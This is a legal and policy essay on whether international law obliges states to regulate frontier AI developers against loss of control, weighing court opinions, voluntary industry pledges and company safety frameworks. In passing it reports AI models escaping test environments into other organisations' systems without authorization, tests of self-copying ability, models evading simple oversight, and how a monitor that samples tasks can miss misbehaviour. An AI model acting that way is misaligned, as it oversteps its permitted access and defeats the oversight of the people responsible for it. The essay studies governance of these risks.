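An accident at the AI developer is a thousand times less likely than one at the chemical plant, but the developer's average yearly damage is ten times higher, so on this measit calls for more care. Now suppose experts cannot agree on the 1 in 10,000 figure. If the true chance is one in a million, the developer's average falls to $200,000 a year, well below the plant's. If it is one in a thousand, the average rises to $200 million, a hundred times the plant's. The same activity could therefore require very little care or a great deal, depending on which estimate is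 right.

Judges do not multiply figures like this, and they also consider things that an average leaves out, above all whether anyone could reverse the damage. But the illustration reflects the principle. In a 2001 passage that Coco and Dias quote, the International Law Commission likewise included activities with a "low probability of causing disastrous harm" alongside those with a high probability of lesser harm.

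The ICJ also expects more from a state with a developed economy and sophisticated institutions than from one without them, and more from any state as its capacity grows. It accepted that a state that cannot obtain or act on scientific information may not be at fault for failing to prevent harm. A wealthy state with its own AI developers and scientists could not claim that it was unable to do so.

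### The evidence on climate and on loss of control

Both climate courts had very strong evidence when they applied stringent due diligence. The ICJ called the specific character of the climate risk "indisputably established". It relied mainly on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the participants agreed were the best available science. Experts and governments review those reports at length, the authors state how confident they are in their findings, and government representatives go through each summary line by line.

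By the time the judges considered climate change, much of the harm was already measurable. The world was 1.1°C warmer in 2011–2020 than in 1850–1900, and the IPCC estimated that 3.3 to 3.6 billion people were highly vulnerable to climate change. The IPCC had published its first assessment in 1990, so governments had had more than thirty years of warnings.

AI has nothing as authoritative. The nearest equivalent is the International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with the backing of about thirty governments. The experts, not the governments, decide its content. In the second edition, from February 2026, they reported that specialists disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. They thought AI systems were showing early signs of the relevant abilities, but not yet at a level that would make loss of control possible.

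More concrete evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It has found that newer models do better on simplified versions of the tasks a system would have to complete to copy itself onto other computers. Because researchers set those tasks, the results are evidence of what models can do, but little evidence of what they would do unprompted. Whether loss of control is foreseeable depends on both, but a government that has read these results can no longer call it pure speculation.

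Druzin and colleagues use weaker evidence, a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey records opinions and predates all of today's frontier models, so a government's lawyers would find it much easier to dismiss than test results from a public institute.

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, writes that the likelihood, causes and timing of catastrophic AI harm all remain contested. Tran concludes that governments should focus more on compensation after the event, since they cannot predict every harm. This is sensible when a chatbot defames a foreign politician, one of Tran's examples of cross-border harm. It helps much less in the worst cases, where Tran says the consequences would exceed what any single state could remedy.

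The ICJ said that the standard rises for all states when generally recognised science shows that significant harm is highly probable. The evidence on loss of control does not meet that test, so an argument for stringent due diligence would have to rest mainly on how grave and irreversible the harm could be. The sliding scale allows such an argument, and a tribunal that took the possibility of catastrophe seriously would probably require more than ordinary care. But the climate opinions don't settle whether severity is enough without high probability, because they dealt with harm that was both severe and highly probable.

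### Precaution and its critics

Courts deal with missing evidence through the precautionary approach. Under its best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The ICJ treats this approach as part of due diligence and adopted the seabed chamber's test, under which a state must respond to "plausible indications of potential risks". This threshold is low, and the British test results probably meet it if the duty covers AI at all.

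Precaution alone cannot bring AI under the duty, though. Druzin and colleagues' argument depends on precaution being a general principle of international law, and they acknowledge that others doubt it is. The World Trade Organization's appeals body said in 1998 that the principle had no authoritative formulation yet outside environmental law, and a trade panel found in 2006 that its legal status was in dispute. In the climate opinions, precaution is part of the duty to prevent environmental harm. It would probably apply to AI if that duty did, but it is poor evidence that the duty extends that far.

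Lawyers also disagree about what precaution requires. On the strongest reading, developers would have to prove a model is safe before selling it. Druzin and colleagues consider this logical because developers hold most of the information, but they admit it lacks enough international support. The ICJ also refused to reverse the burden of proof in Pulp Mills. On the weakest reading, precaution only permits a state to regulate early. The climate courts took a middle position, under which a state must respond to a plausible risk but may take cost into account.

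The best-known criticism of the precautionary principle comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose *Laws of Fear* (2005) argues that strong versions of it are paralysing, because regulating and doing nothing both carry risks and the principle seems to forbid both. Others have applied this criticism to AI. John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, argues that regulators should wait until they know more, because the benefits of AI are certain while there is no consensus that the existential risk is real. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin similarly warned in 2019 that exaggerated fears would create unnecessary barriers to useful technology.

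The right to life can support the critics too. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has urged states to use AI to improve health and protect life. If AI speeds up the discovery of medicines, people could die because a rule delays AI for a year.

Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein himself made an exception for catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate. He accepted a large margin of safety there, as long as governments chose the cheapest effective way to get it. They also recall that small island states were told to wait during the climate negotiations of the early 1990s. Vanuatu's ambassador, Robert van Lierop, answered in 1991, "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

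McGinnis's advice is also weak because waiting produces no knowledge unless somebody studies the risk. The ICJ requires states to seek the information they need to assess a risk, so a government that postponed regulation without studying the danger would be failing in its duty. But the critics are right that precaution does not settle how much delay or expense a given gain in safety is worth. A government that had studied the risk, weighed it against the delay and expense of regulation, and chosen light measures would have an arguable defence.

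## Does international law let a state choose voluntary measures?

A government that has weighed the risk and chosen light measures will say that it was entitled to make that choice, and it has a respectable argument. International law usually sets the aim a state must pursue and lets the state choose the means, and several leading texts state this freedom explicitly. It is less clear how far the freedom goes. It might only let a state choose between two kinds of permit, or it might also let a state rely on a company's promise instead of a statute.

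### The case for free choice

Suppose a state has no law on frontier AI, but it publishes guidance, funds an institute that tests models when developers agree, and has persuaded every developer on its territory to publish a safety framework. A model from one of those developers escapes and causes damage in a neighbouring country, which brings a claim.

Prevention is an obligation of conduct, so a tribunal judges the state's effort. The state's lawyers would first argue that two years spent persuading companies to test their models counts as effort. They would also cite ITLOS, which borrowed a phrase from its seabed chamber and called due diligence a "variable concept". If the content of due diligence depends on the circumstances, they would say, it may not require legislation on a technology that changes faster than parliaments can act.

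Lawyers defending a state's reliance on voluntary measures would also cite article 5 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). It requires "legislative, administrative or other action", and they would stress the word "or". The Commission explained that "other action" was meant to cover the variety of ways in which states could implement the articles. It named particular measures only as guidance and left states to decide which were necessary and appropriate. In its commentary on article 7, it also accepted that operators normally assess the risks of their own projects.

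Human rights law offers similar support. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, recommend a "smart mix" of mandatory and voluntary measures and accept that states generally have discretion over the steps they take. In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), a case about deadly mudslides, the European Court of Human Rights held that the European Convention on Human Rights in principle leaves the choice of means to the state, and that a state that has failed to apply one measure may still meet its duty by another.

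The lawyers' last argument is about treaty wording. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea obliges its parties to adopt "laws and regulations" against several kinds of marine pollution, and they would say that no equivalent clause covers frontier AI. Lawyers also presume that every clause in a treaty has an effect. If due diligence already obliged states to legislate, the drafters would have had no reason to add a clause requiring it.

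These arguments establish that a state may choose how to meet its duty. To win, the state must also show that it may do so without any rules that bind developers.

### What the Commission meant by "other action"

In the next paragraph of its commentary on article 5, the Commission wrote that where private persons or enterprises carry out the dangerous activity, the state's obligation "is limited to establishing the appropriate regulatory framework and applying it". Under this wording, a government need not run AI laboratories itself, but the Commission still considered the regulatory framework mandatory.

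The Commission's examples suggest the same, because none of them resembles a company's unenforced promise. Its examples of measures of implementation include quasi-judicial procedures and a chance for affected people to make representations. Article 5 also requires "suitable monitoring mechanisms", and the Commission used that term to mean the inspections that states generally adopt for hazardous activities.

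Elsewhere in the commentary, the International Law Commission described due diligence as forming policies to prevent harm and then implementing them. It added that states express such policies "in legislation and administrative regulations" and implement them through enforcement mechanisms. That sentence can be read as describing what states usually do rather than setting a rule, but it is hard to reconcile with a policy that exists only in speeches and company documents.

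The commentary also cites the 1986 Sandoz accident, in which chemicals from the Swiss company's plant polluted the Rhine and Germany complained. According to the Commission, the Swiss government acknowledged responsibility for a lack of due diligence in failing to prevent the accident through adequate regulation of its pharmaceutical industry. One government's admission does not establish a rule of customary law, but Switzerland, whose chemical industry was advanced and generally well run, did not argue that it was free to choose its own measures.

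An older case concerns a government that said it lacked the legal power to intervene. During the American Civil War, a British shipyard built the warship Alabama for the Confederacy, and the United States later brought a claim against Britain for the damage the ship did. Britain argued that due diligence meant the care governments ordinarily take in domestic affairs. According to the Commission, the tribunal seemed to prefer the broader American definition and criticised Britain for overlooking a neutral state's obligation "to amend its laws when they were insufficient".

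The Alabama case is fairly close to the AI one, since a private firm built a dangerous ship on the state's territory and the harm fell elsewhere. It is far from a direct precedent, though, because the ship was built for war and the tribunal was applying the law of neutrality. If a developer refused to shut down a model that was spreading abroad, and the government replied that no statute allowed it to step in, the lack of a statute would be part of the complaint against the state.

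The Commission and the courts describe due diligence as varying in how much a state must do, but only above a minimum. The Commission measured it by the care expected of "a good Government", which has a legal system and enough resources to control and monitor the activity. It expected vigilance and monitoring even from poor states. For ultra-hazardous activities, it called for a much higher standard of care in designing policy and more vigour in enforcing it. A wealthy state with frontier developers therefore cannot use this variation to justify doing less.

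### Permission before the activity starts

Article 6 of the 2001 articles is the text hardest to reconcile with a state's reliance on voluntary commitments. It requires the state's prior authorization for any activity within the scope of the articles, any major change to such an activity, and any planned change that would make a harmless activity risky.

The Commission defined authorization as permission from governmental authorities and left its form to each state. A full licence would qualify, and perhaps a simple permit would too. A letter in which a developer tells the ministry that it has finished its own tests would not qualify, because nobody in government would have decided whether to grant permission.

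The Commission's examples of a major change include extra production capacity and the large-scale use of new technology in an existing activity. If the article covered AI, a developer with permission to train one model might need new permission to train a much larger one. Companies already doing the work would need authorization too. The Commission thought they might deserve time to comply, and it left the state to decide whether to halt the work in the meantime. If an operator broke the terms of its authorization, the state would have to act, and end the authorization where necessary.

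The article also obliges a state to find out whether risky activities are taking place on its territory. A government that learns about new models from developers' press releases would have trouble showing that it had done this.

Article 6 is much more persuasive as an argument than as a statement of existing law. The Commission called prior authorization a fundamental principle but offered little authority for it. It cited Trail Smelter and Corfu Channel, neither of which was decided on the need for a permit, and it claimed only that article 6 was "compatible" with what the Trail Smelter tribunal had required. It also wrote of the time when states "assume the obligations under these articles", which sounds like a treaty that states might join later.

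The Commission recommended a convention based on the articles, as states acknowledged in the United Nations General Assembly's *Allocation of loss in the case of transboundary harm* (2006), a resolution on a companion project. But in 2001 the General Assembly "took note" of the articles, according to *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* by Pemmaraju (2023), the Commission's former special rapporteur on the subject. Taking note is about the weakest response the Assembly can give to a text.

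A state could fail to require permits for AI without clearly breaking customary law. It would find it harder to meet the customary duty to assess environmental risks, because the ICJ says each state determines what an assessment must contain "in its domestic legislation or in the authorization process for the project". The Court evidently assumed that a state would have one or the other, but a government has neither if it leaves each developer to decide whether and how to assess a model.

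### What human rights bodies require

The wording of the Guiding Principles does not allow "smart mix" to mean voluntary measures alone, though people sometimes use the phrase that way and the Principles are the text that supporters of voluntary measures most naturally cite. Under Principle 1, states must protect people against abuses by businesses "through effective policies, legislation, regulations and adjudication". The first item listed in Principle 3 is enforcing laws that require businesses to respect human rights and periodically checking whether those laws are adequate, while guidance to companies is third.

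Voluntary conduct still has a place in the scheme. The United Nations text suggests, for instance, that a state could encourage companies to report on their human rights impacts by letting courts give weight to the reports. But it adds that a legal requirement to report can be particularly appropriate where a company's operations pose a significant risk to human rights. Frontier AI would be an obvious candidate for such a requirement, at least by developers' account of what their models might do.

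The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights expressly create no new obligations in international law, so they neither require a state to legislate nor excuse it when another rule does. A state could also cite their commentary, under which human rights law does not generally require states to regulate what their companies do abroad. That position applies more clearly to a mining company with a subsidiary on another continent than to an AI developer that trains and stores its model at home, where only the damage occurs abroad.

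In 2017 another UN body, the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, went further. The Committee monitors the covenant on rights such as health, work and housing. In its General Comment No. 24, it said that states' duty to protect includes adopting a legal framework that requires companies to exercise human rights due diligence. This is a company's own process for finding and reducing the harm it may cause, and is different from the due diligence that international law expects of a state. The Committee also said that the duty extends to harm abroad by companies a state can control.

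The Committee clearly thought encouragement was not enough. Its general comments carry weight as interpretations of the covenant but do not bind states, and governments have often resisted its views on harm abroad. The United States, where the most prominent AI developers are based, signed the covenant in 1977 but has never ratified it, so the comment has the least force there.

The European Court's judgments do bind the states they are made against, and the leading one on dangerous activities is Öneryıldız v. Turkey (2004). In April 1993 a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul buried nearby slum dwellings, killing 39 people. Experts had warned of this danger two years earlier. The Court held that the right to life obliges a state above all to have a legislative and administrative framework that deters threats to life. For dangerous activities, it said, the rules must fit the particular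 activity and its level of risk.

The Court also repeated that states have wide discretion in difficult social and technical matters, and that judges must not impose an impossible burden on them. It saw no contradiction in letting Turkey decide how to make the tip safe while requiring it to have a working system of supervision.

Öneryıldız also weakens what may be the best fallback argument for a state with no AI statute, which is that general laws such as negligence and computer crime law already govern developers. The Court asked for rules that fit the activity, and a general duty to pay for careless damage was not written with escaping software in mind. The state could reply that Öneryıldız involved a tip run by a public authority and a danger that was local and well known, whereas AI development is a private industry and its risk is disputed. Those differences would matter to the outcome,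 but they are less persuasive as a reason for having no framework, since the Court has applied the same requirement to private activities.

In Budayeva, the Court gave governments more latitude with natural disasters than with dangerous human activities, so the case helps the state less than it first seems to.

In Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland (2024), a case brought by older Swiss women over climate change, the Court gave states little discretion over whether to commit to tackling the danger and what targets to set, but wide discretion over how to meet those targets. Switzerland had climate legislation and still lost, by sixteen votes to one, partly because its regulatory framework had critical gaps. For example, the country had not quantified its remaining emissions budget.

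The Court based its judgment on the right to private and family life and on strong climate science, and it warned against applying its earlier environmental case law directly to climate change. It would presumably be as careful about applying its climate reasoning to AI. But a wide choice of means did not excuse the gaps in the state's framework in that case, so it is difficult to see how it could excuse a state with no framework.

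### The missing treaty clause

The state's best argument is the one from treaty wording, but ITLOS has answered much of it. The tribunal derived its requirement of a national system, including legislation, from article 194(1) of the Convention, which requires "measures" without mentioning laws. Article 207 does mention laws and regulations, and the tribunal described them as "a formal means to give effect to" the measures that article 194 already required.

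Article 207 is not redundant on this reading, because it still sets out what states must consider when they write their laws, including internationally agreed standards and recommended practices.

ITLOS accepted that article 194 leaves each state to determine which measures are necessary, but added that these are not simply "whatever measures States deem necessary". It also read "necessary" broadly, to include measures that help achieve the aim as well as indispensable ones. A government therefore could not prove that a statute is unnecessary just by showing that it might manage without one.

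One could object that the judges were interpreting a treaty and that the neighbouring articles were bound to influence them. That objection is fair, so it matters a great deal that the ICJ later adopted the passage as part of customary international law. Even so, the passage concerns environmental harm, and an AI system might do other kinds of damage.

The ICJ also said in its opinion that states may not present their effort as "an entirely voluntary contribution which cannot be subjected to scrutiny", but it was discussing how states cooperate with each other, not what companies promise. In the preceding sentence, which is more relevant here, the Court gave states some discretion over "the means for regulating" their emissions, taking for granted that they will regulate.

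### How a company's promise can count against the state

A developer's voluntary commitment can also help show what a careful state would have required, even though it does not legally bind the state.

The ICJ held in 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, that anyone evaluating environmental risks must consider current standards. In 2025 the ICJ applied this to due diligence and included non-binding norms among those standards. ITLOS likewise listed international rules and standards among the factors that set the level of diligence. It said a state need not copy non-binding standards into its law, but must consider them in good faith. The International Law Commission had already called accepted international standards "a necessary reference point" for judging whether a state's measures are suitable.

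Suppose a country has five frontier developers. Four promise to test every new model before release for the ability to copy itself onto outside computers, and to keep any model that exceeds a certain threshold under tighter security. The fifth makes no promises, the government imposes no requirements on any of the five, and the fifth developer's model escapes.

Four competitors had publicly described the precaution and were prepared to pay for it. Without them, the government could have argued that nobody yet knew what a sensible precaution looked like or whether a company could afford one. With them, the injured state would ask why the government had not made the fifth company do the same. If one of the four had broken its promise instead, the injured state would ask much the same question, because the government knew what the precaution was and left the company free to drop it.

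It is uncertain whether safety frameworks are "standards" in the ICJ's sense. The Court's examples were treaties, decisions by the parties to climate treaties, and recommended technical norms. These all have some collective authority, which one company's policy lacks. The argument that frameworks qualify would be stronger if most developers had adopted the same practice, and stronger still if an international body had recommended it.

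The frameworks are probably more useful as evidence of fact, and they can serve that purpose whether or not they count as norms. A document in which a developer calls a capability dangerous helps prove that the danger was foreseeable, at least to a government that read it. A working test or safeguard helps prove that prevention was possible.

This gives governments less reason than it might seem to prefer an industry that promises very little. A state has to look into the risk itself, so an industry's silence is not much of an excuse. The state would also have to explain why it had neither rules nor industry promises to point to.

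Developers could later weaken their commitments, and the state might argue that the standard of due diligence had fallen too. If a company dropped a test because it did not work, a tribunal should take that seriously, since due diligence depends on the evidence. But if the company dropped it because a rival was about to release a model first, the test would be as feasible as before. Due diligence is an objective standard. The Alabama tribunal was uneasy about letting a state measure itself by its own practices, and a tribunal is even less likely to accept an industry's practices as the measure.

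### How far the choice extends

The texts better support the reading that a state may choose its instruments but must make some of them binding on the companies that create the risk. The Commission, the European Court and the Guiding Principles all give states discretion, but they also expect a legal framework. In the Commission's commentary, these two points appear a paragraph apart.

The strength of that reading depends on the type of harm. For marine pollution, it is close to settled among the parties to the Convention. For other cross-border environmental damage, it rests mainly on the ICJ's advisory opinion. If an escaped AI system killed people or destroyed property abroad, the reading would probably apply by analogy, though a good lawyer could contest it. For stolen data or lost money, it is doubtful that states have a duty of prevention at all, so the reading is at least as doubtful.

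The binding requirements may be light. Under the 2001 articles, a developer can carry out its own risk assessment, and the authority that evaluates it for the government need not be a public body. The Commission presumed, however, that the state would designate that authority and "accept responsibility for the conclusions" it reached. A state could therefore base much of its co-regulation on work developers already do. But a state that only reads what developers choose to publish has neither designated an authority nor accepted responsibility for any conclusions.

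## What do developers promise, and who can enforce it?

A government that relied on voluntary measures would depend on joint pledges and on the large developers' safety frameworks. Groups of companies sometimes sign a joint pledge, usually with a head of state or a minister as host. These pledges are short and vague, and the frameworks are far more specific.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first major joint pledge at the White House. They promised, among other things, to test new models by red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The legal publisher JD Supra called the duties non-binding at the time. Some were also too vague to break. For example, the companies agreed only "generally" to empower their safety teams and advance safety research, according to a summary by the law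 firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023).

The July pledge covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier, so a company behind the frontier could release its most powerful model yet without having to test it under the pledge. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), closed this gap by comparing each new model with the same company's previous best. The companies also said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, which suggests that they saw the pledge as a temporary substitute for law.

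In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged. They contain the strictest promise in any of the joint pledges. Each company agreed to define thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and to publish a framework explaining how it would stay below them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, it promised not to develop or deploy the model.

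The weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds. It should take advice from outsiders, including its home government "as appropriate", but nobody has to approve the thresholds it chooses. A company that wanted to avoid ever reaching its thresholds could set them very high.

### The White House accord of September 2026

The newest American pledge, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, contains no such promise to hold a model back. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) uses Trump's title for it, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general). Amazon and Microsoft, which signed an earlier pledge in 2023, did not sign this one.

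Trump posted the text on his social network, Truth Social. It is two pages long and one of them is signatures, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The wording of the other page is in a news agency report carried by two Indian outlets, webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) and the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Each company promises "four layers of controls and audits":

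1. Internal controls that monitor the model's capabilities and alignment, during training and after release, "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". The controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
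4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The accord's clause on hacking comes closest to addressing loss of control, and it was prompted by recent incidents. Mascellino reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed test incidents.

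The third layer is the most useful for a government, because it brings in someone from outside the company. But the auditor checks only whether the developer's measures are operating as intended. Suppose a developer decides to monitor one in every hundred tasks that its model carries out inside the company. If the monitor checked exactly that share, the auditor could report that it was operating as intended, even if the model had misbehaved in the other ninety-nine. To find fault with the design, the auditor would need an outside standard, which the accord doesn't contain. The companies only agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

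The accord also omits several terms that would make it easier to apply. It sets no capability threshold and no duty to stop training or withdraw a model. It does not require a company to publish an audit or send it to the government.

In December 2026 the companies and the government's AI task force set dates for the four layers. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists SpaceX in place of xAI, which SpaceX had acquired earlier in the year. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. There is no deadline for auditors to finish their work. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 adds in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) that nobody has yet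 fully defined the "key areas" that the controls must monitor.

The accord has no penalty and no enforcer. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, reported that the government announced no enforcement mechanism and that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In a later IAPP report, LaCasse calls the December deadlines "binding" but also says it is unknown what would happen to a company that missed one (*UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). Stan describes the pledges as still voluntary, which fits the evidence better.

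Supporters don't dispute this. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a path towards a standard of self-regulation. The signatories wrote that over time it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law. That is more tentative than in 2023, when companies expected their promises to last only until regulation arrived.

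### The Dumfries House Principles

The British counterpart is even less specific. King Charles met AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that hosts private discussions of international affairs, then worked out ten principles with them in confidential talks and published the result on 4 December.

Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists all ten principles. Three relate most closely to loss of control: prudence at the frontier is common sense, AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design", and human accountability must hold "where stakes are ultimate". None of the headline principles contains a test that a model could fail, though each comes with practical implications, such as a person's right to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most serious decisions about health or justice.

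It isn't clear who has promised anything. LaCasse, citing the BBC, refers to companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as signatories, but *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the document has no list of signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) mentions only participants who contributed. The foundation, which drafted the principles, also states that it did not aim to prescribe a regulatory system, so a government could hardly present them as its system for controlling AI.

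### What the companies' own frameworks promise

The developers' frameworks contain most of the detail. The three best-known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. All three have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. This threshold matters for loss of control because a company whose models do most of its research has fewer people who understand what it is building and less time to notice a mistake.

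The table compares those thresholds. The OpenAI column follows the version of April 2025, and the Google DeepMind column the version of September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve | Lower: the model helps each researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would. Higher: it can fully automate AI research, or it yields a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 | The model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, or can do the work of any Google team that improves AI at a similar cost |
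| Who decides | Chief executive and a designated safety officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | Internal governance councils |
| Main response | A public report on the risk and how the company is handling it | Lower: tighter security. Higher: a halt to development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Tighter security, and a reviewed argument that the model is safe before release or large-scale internal use |

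OpenAI's higher threshold is the only one of these that clearly requires the company to stop, but it is set very high. A model could do much of OpenAI's research before anyone had to conclude that it had cut the time needed to develop a new generation of models by four-fifths and sustained that gain for several months.

The frameworks offer less on the danger of a model resisting control. In 2025 OpenAI put self-copying and the undermining of safeguards among its "research categories", risks that it studies but has not tied to a threshold. Google DeepMind went further and defined two levels for a model that can work out its own situation and evade simple oversight. It proposed automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning at the first level. It candidly acknowledged that safeguards for a model that could reason in ways people cannot monitor still needed research, so a government could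 not count them as a precaution.

Each company judges its own results, even though declaring a threshold met could cost it money. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic. In a November 2026 securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its AI research threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had written that it did not think its newest released model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. An outsider would struggle to show that either was wrong.

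Anthropic mostly promises to respond with an explanation. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) makes a chain of claims about misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. It claims, for example, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The report also has a section on its limitations and a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the risk assessment. Publishing the argument is valuable because outside experts can attack it, but Anthropic does not need to persuade them before it carries on.

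In October 2026 the company acknowledged that policies against deploying dangerous models might need to be combined with measures on the pace of research, and it plans a framework on this by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). It declared the threshold met about two months before that framework was due.

### Clauses that let a company change its promise

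All three developers reserve the right to revise their frameworks. In its August report, Anthropic listed the changes to its policy since the previous report, including new thresholds for AI research and for biological and chemical weapons, and new rules on what it may redact and how it governs and reviews the reports. Some revision is healthy because early thresholds were partly guesswork, and an updated threshold isn't necessarily weaker. But Anthropic needs no outside permission to strengthen or weaken its thresholds.

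Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals with target dates. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) explains that Anthropic moves a goal to an archive once it has completed or "meaningfully modified" it. The archive keeps the old wording, so readers can compare it with the new version. This makes it harder for Anthropic to back away from a goal unnoticed, though it may still do so openly.

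The clauses about competitors are more troubling for anyone who wants to rely on the frameworks. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework has a looser condition. The company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

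Anthropic used to have a clause like OpenAI's. In its October 2024 policy, it reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent measures, reasoning that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, it dropped its general promise to pause if its safeguards fell short, and separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. It still promised to delay development, but only if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

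These clauses make sense for a single company. If a reckless rival has already released a dangerous model, a careful developer that stops gives up its influence and may not make anyone safer. But when several companies adopt such clauses, the least careful company can weaken the others' promises. If three developers have these clauses and a fourth, with no framework, releases a model without safeguards, each of the three may relax its own. A government that relied on the three frameworks for safety would have the least protection when competition was most intense and the need for protection was greatest.

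Anthropic's chief executive seems to recognise the problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. In their frameworks, developers say they are willing to do so under certain conditions, but a requirement has to come from someone outside the company.

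### False statements to customers and investors

California law partly imposes that requirement. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, obliges large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties. Each company still writes its own framework and may change it if it publishes its reasons. Where no such statute applies, anyone who wants to enforce a promise has to use general law, which legislators mostly wrote for other purposes.

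Consumer protection law applies when a company says something false. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce, and the states have similar laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asks whether a statement is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their choice. If a developer falsely announced that it had tested whether a model could copy itself, the FTC would have a plausible case, but it would still need to show that the claim mattered to buyers. A bank that runs an AI agent on its own servers might well care about such a test, but someone who pays twenty dollars a month for help with emails probably would not.

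It is much harder for the FTC to act against a company that openly changes its promise. In 2004 the agency acted against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading courses. The company had promised not to share customers' personal data, then changed its privacy policy to allow sharing. The FTC objected partly because the company applied the new policy to data it had already collected. A developer that weakens its framework for next year's model has taken nothing from its users under the old terms, so the Gateway case gives the FTC little help against it.

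The agency's remedies are also slow. For a first deception, it usually obtains an order about future conduct and can seek civil penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted an order on privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it. That process suits a company that keeps misusing data, but an escaped AI system could cause serious harm the first time it fails. The government must also be willing to bring the case. Duball noticed that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI.

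Securities law lets investors sue a company that misleads them about something important to the value of its shares. Courts distinguish between factual claims and aspirations. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit against Hewlett-Packard over its chief executive's breaches of the company's ethics code, because such codes mostly express ideals. The coal company Massey Energy had told investors that its safety record was good before an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010. A judge let the investors' suit proceed, and Massey settled for $265 million. A developer's claim to be "committed to responsible AI" is like Hewlett-Packard's code, while a statement that it tests every model for a particular capability before release is closer to Massey's claims about its safety record.

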